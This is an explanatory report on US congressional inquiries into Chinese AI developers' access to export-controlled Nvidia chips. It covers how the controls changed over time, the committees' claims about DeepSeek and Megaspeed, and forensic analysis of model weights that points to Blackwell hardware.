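# Congressional investigations of Chinese AI developers' access to export-controlled chips

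## Which chips are controlled, and who in Congress has investigated?

Since April 2025, US congressional committees have investigated how Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) developers obtain advanced American chips that require a US government licence for sale to China. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them together to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designed most of the chips in dispute.

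The committees have focused mostly on two companies. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose model startled the American industry in early 2025 because it rivalled US models at an apparently much lower cost. Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that has bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. In both cases, investigators want to know whether chips were diverted, meaning moved to a place or user other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities.

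An export-controlled chip is one that needs a US licence for sale to certain countries or users. The government has changed which chips are controlled several times since 2022, so whether a Chinese company broke the rules, or someone broke them on its behalf, depends heavily on when the chips were bought. A Chinese developer may have lawfully bought thousands of chips that are controlled today.

### What Nvidia could sell to China, and when

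The controls on AI chips began on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it would immediately need a licence to export the A100, then its leading data-centre chip, and the forthcoming H100 to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing on 31 August. In October the Commerce Department wrote the controls into its export regulations. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, slower versions made only for the Chinese market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, Nvidia designed each such substitute to stay below the official limits on performance and interconnect speed (the rate at which chips exchange data) while running the same software.

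That arrangement lasted about a year. In a filing of 17 October 2023, Nvidia (2023) told investors that a new rule covered the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and H100, along with any system containing them, including servers. The rule also applied to countries other than China, such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It was due to take effect on 17 November. Fortune (2023) cited a report that Nvidia was hurrying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately, according to a second filing reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. An H800 sale invoiced in early November 2023 therefore fell under the rule, although the original timetable would have allowed it.

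Nvidia's next substitute was the H20. The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity that month. Since 2022 the US has also restricted the sale of any chip for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, even if the chip doesn't otherwise need a licence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent had very likely breached this restriction by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model.

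The H200, a more powerful chip, has always needed a licence, and for a long time the government reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, put that policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP, an official measure of computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Less advanced chips on sale in the United States qualify too.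 Chips above either limit remain under the presumption of denial.

To get the case-by-case review, an exporter has to accept these conditions among others:

- Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured by total TPP, may not exceed half of what has gone to customers in the United States.
- Chinese orders may not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers would otherwise use.
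- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, though it may do so by sampling.
- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, and that no such user will get remote access to them.
- The exporter must give BIS the customer's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

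These checks differ in strength. A laboratory can determine what kind of chip is in a shipment. The military certification concerns how a customer in China will use the chip, and the exporter relies largely on that customer for the information. BIS has committed to confirming "relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require anyone to inspect the Chinese data centre.

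The new policy had little effect for months. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Sales then rose, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. But on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that the US approvals were still in place.

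| Nvidia chip | Sale to China without a licence | Position since then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Lawful until 26 August 2022, before the H100 went on sale | Needs a licence | Nvidia's filing of 31 August 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Lawful until 23 October 2023 | Needs a licence | Nvidia; Fox Business |
| H20 | Lawful until 9 April 2025, except for large supercomputers | Needs a licence | Fidelity |
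| H200 | Never lawful | Presumption of denial until 15 January 2026, case-by-case review from that day; Nvidia announced a halt to shipments on 17 November 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security; Reuters |

In its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House committee that opened the first inquiry wrote that the company reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export to China (quoted in Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*). That description would include H800s bought in the summer of 2023, when their sale would have been legal.

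### How a chip gets from Nvidia to an AI developer

A developer cannot use a GPU until someone has built it into a server with memory, power, cooling and network connections. Nvidia leaves much of that work, and much of the selling, to others. In a typical chain, Nvidia supplies the chips to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which sells finished machines, often through a distributor or regional partner. A cloud company buys the machines, installs them in a data centre and rents out time on them to an AI developer, which uses them to train a model. One firm may fill two of these roles, and some chains include extra resellers.

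Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through other companies rather than directly to end users. According to Tom's Hardware, this works well in ordinary markets because it lets a chip designer reach many customers. It suits export controls badly because the rules depend on who uses a chip and where, while officials apply them mainly at the point of sale and shipment, relying on what buyers declare about the end use. Individual chips also become much harder to trace once they are shipped inside complete servers.

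In April 2025, House investigators asked Nvidia for a list of customers in China and certain other Asian countries that had bought its AI chips. A list drawn from Nvidia's sales records would name the companies that paid Nvidia, but it might not name the developers using the chips, which could have been resold two or three times.

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It drew officials' attention when it appeared to import more than its known data centres could hold. Singapore's government has confirmed an investigation into possible export-control violations. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

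### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese developer can also rent remote access to an American chip that never enters China. For most of the period under investigation, this was generally lawful. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could rent out H100s to a developer in Beijing, even though shipping the same chips to Beijing would have required a licence.

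In its January 2026 rule, BIS kept its presumption of denial for chip exports to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever the chips were going. The legality of selling chips to a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia could therefore depend on who owned it, but usually not on the nationality of the customers who rented its machines.

In November 2026 BIS limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives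 the details. Since 19 November a company has needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It would take about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP to reach that threshold, and more H200s, which score below the ceiling.

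The rule counts data centres that share their work over a network as one when applying the threshold. An operator that began with other customers may need a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

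This new requirement does not cover rentals below the threshold. The legal status of older rentals is now less settled. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS included in the rule several "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. But under the interpretation BIS had published since 2009, evidence that a Chinese developer trained a model on H100s in Malaysia in 2024 does not by itself show a violation. Evidence that the machines were later moved to China would be far more serious.

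### What BIS and the Justice Department do

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, it decides which items need a licence, grants or refuses applications, and regulates both the export of American goods and their later movement between foreign countries. It also investigates violations and can impose civil penalties. The remote-access rule was unusual because, according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release.

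The Justice Department can prosecute people and companies for deliberately breaking the export rules. It leads the criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The department has also subpoenaed Nvidia in connection with Megaspeed, though a source told McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt that Nvidia was not the target (*DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company*, 2026).

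Congressional committees gather and publish information, and use it to press the two agencies or to write new law. Congress cannot issue licences or prosecute anyone.

### The committees

Five committees have taken part, for different reasons.

- The Select Committee, a House committee on American competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), started first. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs it. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into Nvidia's sales across Asia, and FDD's *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025) records that it pointed to the arrest in Singapore of three people who had allegedly sold advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.
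- The House Foreign Affairs Committee, under Brian Mast, has responsibility in the House for export-control law and questions BIS about its work.
- The House Intelligence Committee, under Rick Crawford, came in because of suspicions of espionage.
- The House Energy and Commerce Committee, under Brett Guthrie, bases its interest on its authority over interstate commerce, supply chains and most of the American AI industry, as set out in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.
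- The Senate Banking Committee, under Tim Scott, has responsibility for export controls in the Senate.

Four of the five joined in November 2026, partly over chips and partly because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had admitted to an affair. Press reports identified the other person as Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom the US government reportedly believes to have spied for China. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes the response from both parties. The House chairmen's first joint letter dealt with Jensen Huang's contacts with Alice Huang and Nvidia's defences against foreign espionage (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). Moolenaar also spoke of "possible chip diversion". Findings on espionage would not establish how Chinese developers got their chips, so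 the two questions need separate evidence.

In a separate Democratic inquiry, Gregory Meeks, the party's senior member on Foreign Affairs, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked the Commerce Department for records of Nvidia's contacts with the officials investigating Megaspeed. Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, which will affect who leads the inquiries and what they cover.

A request is a letter the recipient may decline, while a subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. In a transcribed interview, a witness answers a committee's questions in private, with every word recorded. The witness may appear voluntarily or under subpoena.

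Moolenaar had said that the House committees would subpoena Jensen Huang if he did not agree to a date, but Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, agreed to appear voluntarily (House Select Committee on China, *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). Teter was interviewed under oath (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee questioned Huang (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees*, 2026). He testified for nearly 12 hours, and the transcript is 253 pages long (Ruwitch, *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, 2026). Two days later, he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators of both parties asked him about smuggling and Nvidia's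 sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott has also called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to a hearing on 10 December.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | The Select Committee publishes its DeepSeek report and asks Nvidia for customer lists, communications and contracts by 30 April | Mintz |
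| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens H200 sales to China to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 5 November 2026 | Three House chairmen ask Jensen Huang for a closed-door briefing | House Select Committee on China |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive | Mollenkamp |
| 12 November 2026 | The House chairmen request transcribed interviews, and Scott calls Jensen Huang to a Senate hearing | Mollenkamp |
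| 17 November 2026 | The House chairmen announce that Jensen Huang and Teter will appear voluntarily | House Select Committee on China |
| 18 November 2026 | Guthrie asks Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings by 2 December | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 20 November 2026 | News of the request by Meeks and Kamlager-Dove, with answers due on 1 December | EconoTimes |
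| 1 December 2026 | Jensen Huang gives his transcribed interview | CBS News |
| 2 December 2026 | Teter gives his transcribed interview | House Select Committee on China |
| 2 December 2026 | News of the Justice Department's subpoenas to Nvidia | McGreevy and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee | Hendrix |
| 4 December 2026 | News of the release of Jensen Huang's House transcript | Ruwitch |

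## What did the House inquiry establish about DeepSeek's chips?

The Select Committee has set out its case on DeepSeek's chips mainly in a report of 16 April 2025 and a letter of 28 January 2026, which quotes records Nvidia gave the committee. Neither document identifies a seller, an invoice or a shipment through which a controlled chip reached DeepSeek illegally. The report relies on an outside estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had. About five-sixths of the chips in that estimate were models that Chinese companies could lawfully buy for at least part of the time they were on sale. A private research group provided stronger evidence in November 2026 that DeepSeek has used chips it could not lawfully import, but that evidence does not establish where the chips were.

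### The sources behind *DeepSeek Unmasked*

The chapter on chips in the Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) cites only published material: an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry; articles from the Wall Street Journal, Reuters, Tom's Hardware, Fox Business and Fierce Electronics; Nvidia's financial filings; and a BIS rule. Another figure, in the chapter on DeepSeek's ownership, comes partly from a 2024 paper by DeepSeek's engineers. The report also covers user data, censorship and the alleged copying of American models, and on some of these subjects the committee had its own evidence, including Chinese company filings and a written statement from OpenAI.

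| Claim about chips | Source the committee cited |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek shares a supercomputer with 10,000 A100s with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that has the same founder | The engineers' paper, a Chinese newspaper and an online post |
| DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips and has ordered thousands more H20s | SemiAnalysis |
| Nvidia has made over 1 million chips for the Chinese market since March 2024 | SemiAnalysis |
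| Nvidia designed many of its chips to stay just inside the US controls | Fierce Electronics |
| Jensen Huang told a senior engineer to design a chip that would avoid the 2022 controls | Wall Street Journal |
| Nvidia books a large share of its sales in Singapore, but shipments there bring in less than 2 per cent of its revenue | Nvidia's filings; Reuters |
| Singapore charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek | Reuters |
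| Singapore police raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people | Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese buyers are getting round the controls to order Nvidia's newest chips | Wall Street Journal |
| The Commerce Department is investigating whether DeepSeek illegally imported chips from Singapore | Fox Business |

The report's most specific evidence of a route for chips to DeepSeek is the case of three people in Singapore who had been charged but not convicted. The committee described the charges more firmly than its source did, writing that the authorities had charged the three "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". According to the Reuters headline in its footnote, the charge was fraud, and the link to Nvidia chips came from the media. In another Reuters headline in the footnotes, from 3 March 2025, a Singapore minister says that servers in the case "may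 contain Nvidia chips".

The last two claims in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. The Wall Street Journal article concerned Chinese buyers in general. Fox Business wrote that the United States was "reportedly" investigating DeepSeek, and even a confirmed investigation would show only that officials thought the question was worth asking.

### Where the figure of 60,000 comes from

The estimate dates from 31 January 2025, when Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, for SemiAnalysis, that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They also wrote that High-Flyer, which set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023, had invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021. The two figures add up to 60,000.

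Apart from the SemiAnalysis estimate, the committee's report has evidence only for the A100s, from the paper by DeepSeek's engineers. For the other chips, the committee repeated the estimate but wrote "at least" where SemiAnalysis had written "around".

| Chip | Estimated number | Could a Chinese company lawfully buy it without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes: High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before the controls |
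| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the date of the estimate, except for large supercomputers |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

Lawful purchases could therefore account for up to 50,000 of the 60,000 chips. The number may be lower because SemiAnalysis did not date the H800 purchases, and any sale after October 2023 would have needed a licence. The exception for supercomputers may also matter. In a letter to the Commerce Department dated 18 July 2025, the Select Committee put the threshold at roughly 4,550 H20s in a single system. DeepSeek's estimated 30,000 H20s would be enough for six such systems, but Patel and colleagues say the chips are spread over several places, and nobody has published a count for any one site.

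The 10,000 H100s are harder to explain because Nvidia needed a licence to sell that chip to China from the time it came on the market. If they were in China, someone had probably broken the export rules, but DeepSeek's access may have been legal if it was using them in another country. Patel and colleagues did not say where the chips were. They attributed DeepSeek's computing power mainly to "the lag in export controls", meaning that the government had restricted each chip only after Nvidia had been selling it for some time.

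The committee partly accepted this. It complained that Nvidia had designed many of the chips so that it could keep exporting to China, which implies that those exports were legal. But it also claimed "growing evidence of a coordinated effort" by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to import banned chips.

The timing of the report also made the total look worse. The committee described the 60,000 chips as "currently restricted", which was true of all four models on 16 April 2025, but the H20 had needed a licence for only a week. Ten days earlier, the description would have been true of only 30,000 chips.

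### How the committee's wording changed

In the report, the committee wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears to be" powered by Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of restricted ones. It dropped most of these qualifications in later documents.

The press release of the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), was still cautious about the law, saying that the chips "may have been obtained in circumvention of U.S. export controls". But it went further than the report on the facts by saying that DeepSeek was reportedly "developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". SemiAnalysis had instead estimated how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use for all purposes, including financial trading.

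The release also accused Nvidia of "corporate complicity," saying Jensen Huang had ordered a modified chip after the October 2023 restrictions. The report links that order to the 2022 controls instead. The committee's Democrats left the accusation out of their version of the release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), but kept the sentence about the 60,000 chips.

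Nine days later, the committee also dropped its caution about the law. Its weekly recap, *The Select* (2025), stated as fact that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek, which had acquired them "via shell companies and third-party vendors". *DeepSeek Unmasked* mentions neither, and the recap gives no source for them. The recap also names the A100 among the restricted chips that raised concerns about enforcement, although the A100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate dated from 2021.

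In the July letter, the committee claimed that its April report had "detailed" how H20s "directly enabled" the development of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The April report gives estimates of the number of H20s and of further orders, but contains nothing about which chips DeepSeek used for R1. By January 2026, Moolenaar was citing the same report to support the statement that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China".

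The April report and its press release are therefore a better guide than the recap to what the committee knew in 2025. They support a suspicion of illegal purchases, which the recap presents as a finding.

### What the committee asked Nvidia

Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, also wrote to Nvidia when they published the report. According to ML Strategies (2025), a Washington consultancy, they argued that DeepSeek's ability to build such advanced models suggested that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist" in the controls. That ability is weak evidence of diversion, since DeepSeek had said it trained its model on H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023.

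The two lawmakers asked Nvidia for a customer list, its communications with DeepSeek, and its contracts with any Chinese entity that the US government had prohibited or restricted. According to Claims Journal (2025), the list was to cover customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. That threshold would have limited the list to large buyers and missed anyone who split a large order among several small companies.

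Nvidia denied any wrongdoing, and its public reply dealt mostly with Singapore. The committee had found in the company's accounts that China brought in about 25 per cent of sales in January 2022 and Singapore less than 5 per cent, but that their positions reversed after the controls began. Few chips were actually going to Singapore, so the committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting the rest.

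Nvidia said the Singapore figure "indicates the billing address, often for subsidiaries of our U.S. customers", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. The company said it shipped the products elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan, and not to China.

This explanation accounts for the gap between sales and shipments, and the committee's leaders already knew part of it. In a January 2025 letter, written before the report, they cited an Nvidia filing as evidence that most of the products went to users outside Singapore. But the explanation does not rule out diversion. Nvidia was describing where it had sent its products, and a customer could have moved them afterwards. A company buying for a hidden Chinese customer might also have used a Singapore billing address, as an American subsidiary would. To tell the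 two kinds of buyer apart, the committee would need to know who the customers were and where their machines ended up.

### What Nvidia's records showed, according to Moolenaar

Nvidia gave the committee documents, some of which Moolenaar described in his letter of 28 January 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter is about technical help and contains little about how DeepSeek got its chips. Moolenaar does not say when DeepSeek bought them, from whom, or how many it had.

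His main claim is that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train its V3 model on "deprecated" H800s so efficiently that it came close to the best American models. In his view, this undermined the controls, which were meant to hold Chinese developers back by limiting their hardware. He cites two quotations that he attributes to Nvidia's records. One describes an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The other, which he calls "internal reporting", reads "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

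Both passages appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published 13 months before the letter. The sentence about GPU-hours is in the abstract. The other is in the introduction, where DeepSeek's engineers credit the low training cost to "our optimized co-design". The simplest explanation is that someone at Nvidia copied or summarised the paper, and the committee then found the passages in Nvidia's files.

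"Co-design" was also DeepSeek's usual term for its own work. Its engineers had used it in the title of their 2024 paper about the A100 supercomputer, which the committee cited in *DeepSeek Unmasked*. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), also by DeepSeek engineers, presents V3 as an example of "hardware-software co-design".

According to the technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a short piece of text), which greatly reduces the amount of calculation. The engineers did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. They also wrote software that lets the chips exchange data while calculating, so the chips spend little time waiting for each other.

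That last step was especially useful on the H800 because it let DeepSeek's engineers work around the chip's connections, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 controls. Patel and colleagues note that the H800 has the same computing power as an H100 but lower network bandwidth.

Nvidia may well have helped DeepSeek, since it knows its chips better than anyone and Moolenaar says the records show "extensive technical support". But his two quotations are not evidence of this, because DeepSeek had published the same words about its own work. The letter gives no title, date or page number for the Nvidia records and describes no specific advice, so a reader cannot judge how much Nvidia contributed.

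Other quotations seem to come from Nvidia. One is a proposal for "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM", a ready-made package that lets businesses run a model on Nvidia's chips. Moolenaar also cites Nvidia material about using R1 to write software for GPUs. These show that Nvidia wanted to distribute and use DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek had released for free download. They are not evidence of where DeepSeek got its chips.

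Moolenaar also concedes that Nvidia had no reason at the time to treat DeepSeek differently from other customers. DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist, and "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". Nvidia treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support", and Moolenaar does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by giving that support. He says the Chinese military later adopted DeepSeek's models, and argues that if Nvidia could not foresee this, exporters cannot reliably certify that a Chinese customer is civilian.

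Moolenaar quotes Nvidia as saying that it works with DeepSeek "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". In other words, developers who do well on Nvidia's chips make those chips more attractive to others, and Nvidia learns from them. Moolenaar also cites a July 2025 CNN interview in which Jensen Huang said "we don't have to worry" about China's armed forces using American chips.

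As in 2025, the committee's publicity went beyond its letter. The press release of 29 January 2026 describes Nvidia products that DeepSeek used and the People's Liberation Army "then procured". The letter describes military bodies using DeepSeek's models but does not report that they bought Nvidia chips. News coverage concentrated on Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reproduced the passage with the two quotations from "NVIDIA records".

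### What 2.788 million GPU-hours can tell us

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" lists 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final adjustments. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that V3 cost less than $6 million.

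The total is the number of chips multiplied by the number of hours they ran. Many combinations give the same answer:

| Chips running at once | Time needed for 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 2,048, the cluster DeepSeek disclosed | 57 days |
| 10,000, the estimated number of H800s | 12 days |
| 60,000, the whole estimated stock | 2 days |

The bottom row is only an illustration, since it treats every chip as an H800 and assumes that 60,000 of them could work together without losing any speed. But it shows why the figure in Moolenaar's letter is not enough to determine how many chips DeepSeek had. The paper's other figure, 2,048 H800s, is more useful because it sets a minimum for the number DeepSeek had access to.

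DeepSeek may have had far more chips than the 2,048 it reported using to train V3. Its engineers state that their total leaves out earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues point out that all large AI developers own many more chips than they commit to a single training run, because they also need them for research and serving users. Ten thousand H800s running for a year would provide 87.6 million GPU-hours, about 31 times what V3's training required. DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips for training V3 and SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 chips overall can therefore both be correct.

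Outsiders can check whether the disclosed figures are plausible. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Will DePue, estimates the computation needed for a training run using the standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token of training text. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DePue assumed that the chips ran at 35 per cent of their rated speed for two to three months, and concluded that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them. The 2,048 chips reported in DeepSeek's paper fall within that range, although the estimate relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

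DePue also looked for traces of the hardware in V3 and found ones that match the Hopper generation. His method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so the claim that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and not on chips that Nvidia could never freely sell to China, still depends on the company's word.

### Later claims about Blackwell chips

The dispute over DeepSeek's newer models is about Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper. The date of purchase matters much less here, because Blackwell data-centre chips have always needed a licence for export to China. According to Unemployment Labs, nobody has reported that the government granted one.

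The first claims came from the press. The Decoder described a report that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, to develop its next model. According to the article, Blackwell has special hardware for "sparse attention", a technique DeepSeek uses to save computing power by activating only parts of a model at a time. This would give DeepSeek a motive to obtain the chips, but does not show that the company had them.

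In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official accused DeepSeek more directly, telling Reuters that it had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. According to the Arab News version of the story, the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Another Reuters story, published in The Standard as *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*, added that DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

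Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. In a statement quoted by Deccan Herald, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" and to stretching the idea of national security too far, without confirming or denying the accusation.

The official may have had good intelligence but gave the public no way to check it. The official was wrong about one detail, expecting the model as early as the following week. DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April.

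The first public technical evidence came from DePue's analysis on 12 November 2026. It uses only the models' weights, the parameters that DeepSeek publishes. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. These numbers also depend partly on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes the numbers, but traces of the original pattern remain. DePue recovered those traces and searched for the combination of seed and hardware that would reproduce them.

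V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, which fits Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300. V4-Pro matched one with 152 cores, which fits the GB200 and GB300, also Blackwell products. The only alternative DePue had identified was a specially configured AMD chip, which would also have needed a US licence. He ruled it out for V4-Flash and reproduced that model's match on real Blackwell hardware. He considers the AMD chip very unlikely for V4-Pro but has not ruled it out.

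Two results support the match. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The match is also much stronger than chance would explain. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some would have fitted fairly well by luck, but he calculated that the best accidental match should reach only about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. For each of the six Chinese models in which he found Blackwell traces, including DeepSeek's two, the strongest result was at least 49 sigma.

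The traces come from the chip that created the starting numbers. A developer could in theory create those on one Blackwell and train the model on something else, though it is hard to see why DeepSeek would. DePue estimates that if DeepSeek trained the models on the same hardware, it needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro. These estimates are rough, and his full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000.

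DePue's results support the official's claim about the type of chip, and they suggest that any attempt to remove the evidence was incomplete. They do not support the claim about Inner Mongolia. DePue states that his findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.

DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells in another country, which was generally legal when it was training V4, or acquired them through a foreign subsidiary. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, June 2026) reported that US officials feared Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to get the chips through a gap in the rules, which the government was trying to close with new guidance. That concern was about Chinese companies in general, and nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek used such a subsidiary.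 The claim that its Blackwells were smuggled into China still depends on press reports and an unnamed official.

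## What can trade, tax and tender records show?

Customs data show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff counted about 86,000 chips when they visited Megaspeed's sites. No published record shows any of the other roughly 50,000 arriving in China.

Tenders and tax invoices identify organisations in China that sought or bought restricted chips, often only a few at a time. They seldom show how the chips entered the country.

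| Record | Who creates it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Customs declaration | The importer or exporter, or its agent, for the customs authority | Names and addresses of both companies, date, description of the goods, customs code, value, ports |
| Company registration | The company, for a government registry | Directors, shareholders, registered address, sometimes accounts |
| Chinese tax invoice | The seller, through the tax authority's system | Seller, buyer, goods, quantity, price, tax |
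| Tender and award notice | The buyer, usually a public body | Buyer, specification and budget; the award notice adds the supplier and price |
| Data centre lease | The operator and its tenant | Site, power capacity, rent, length of contract; rarely public |

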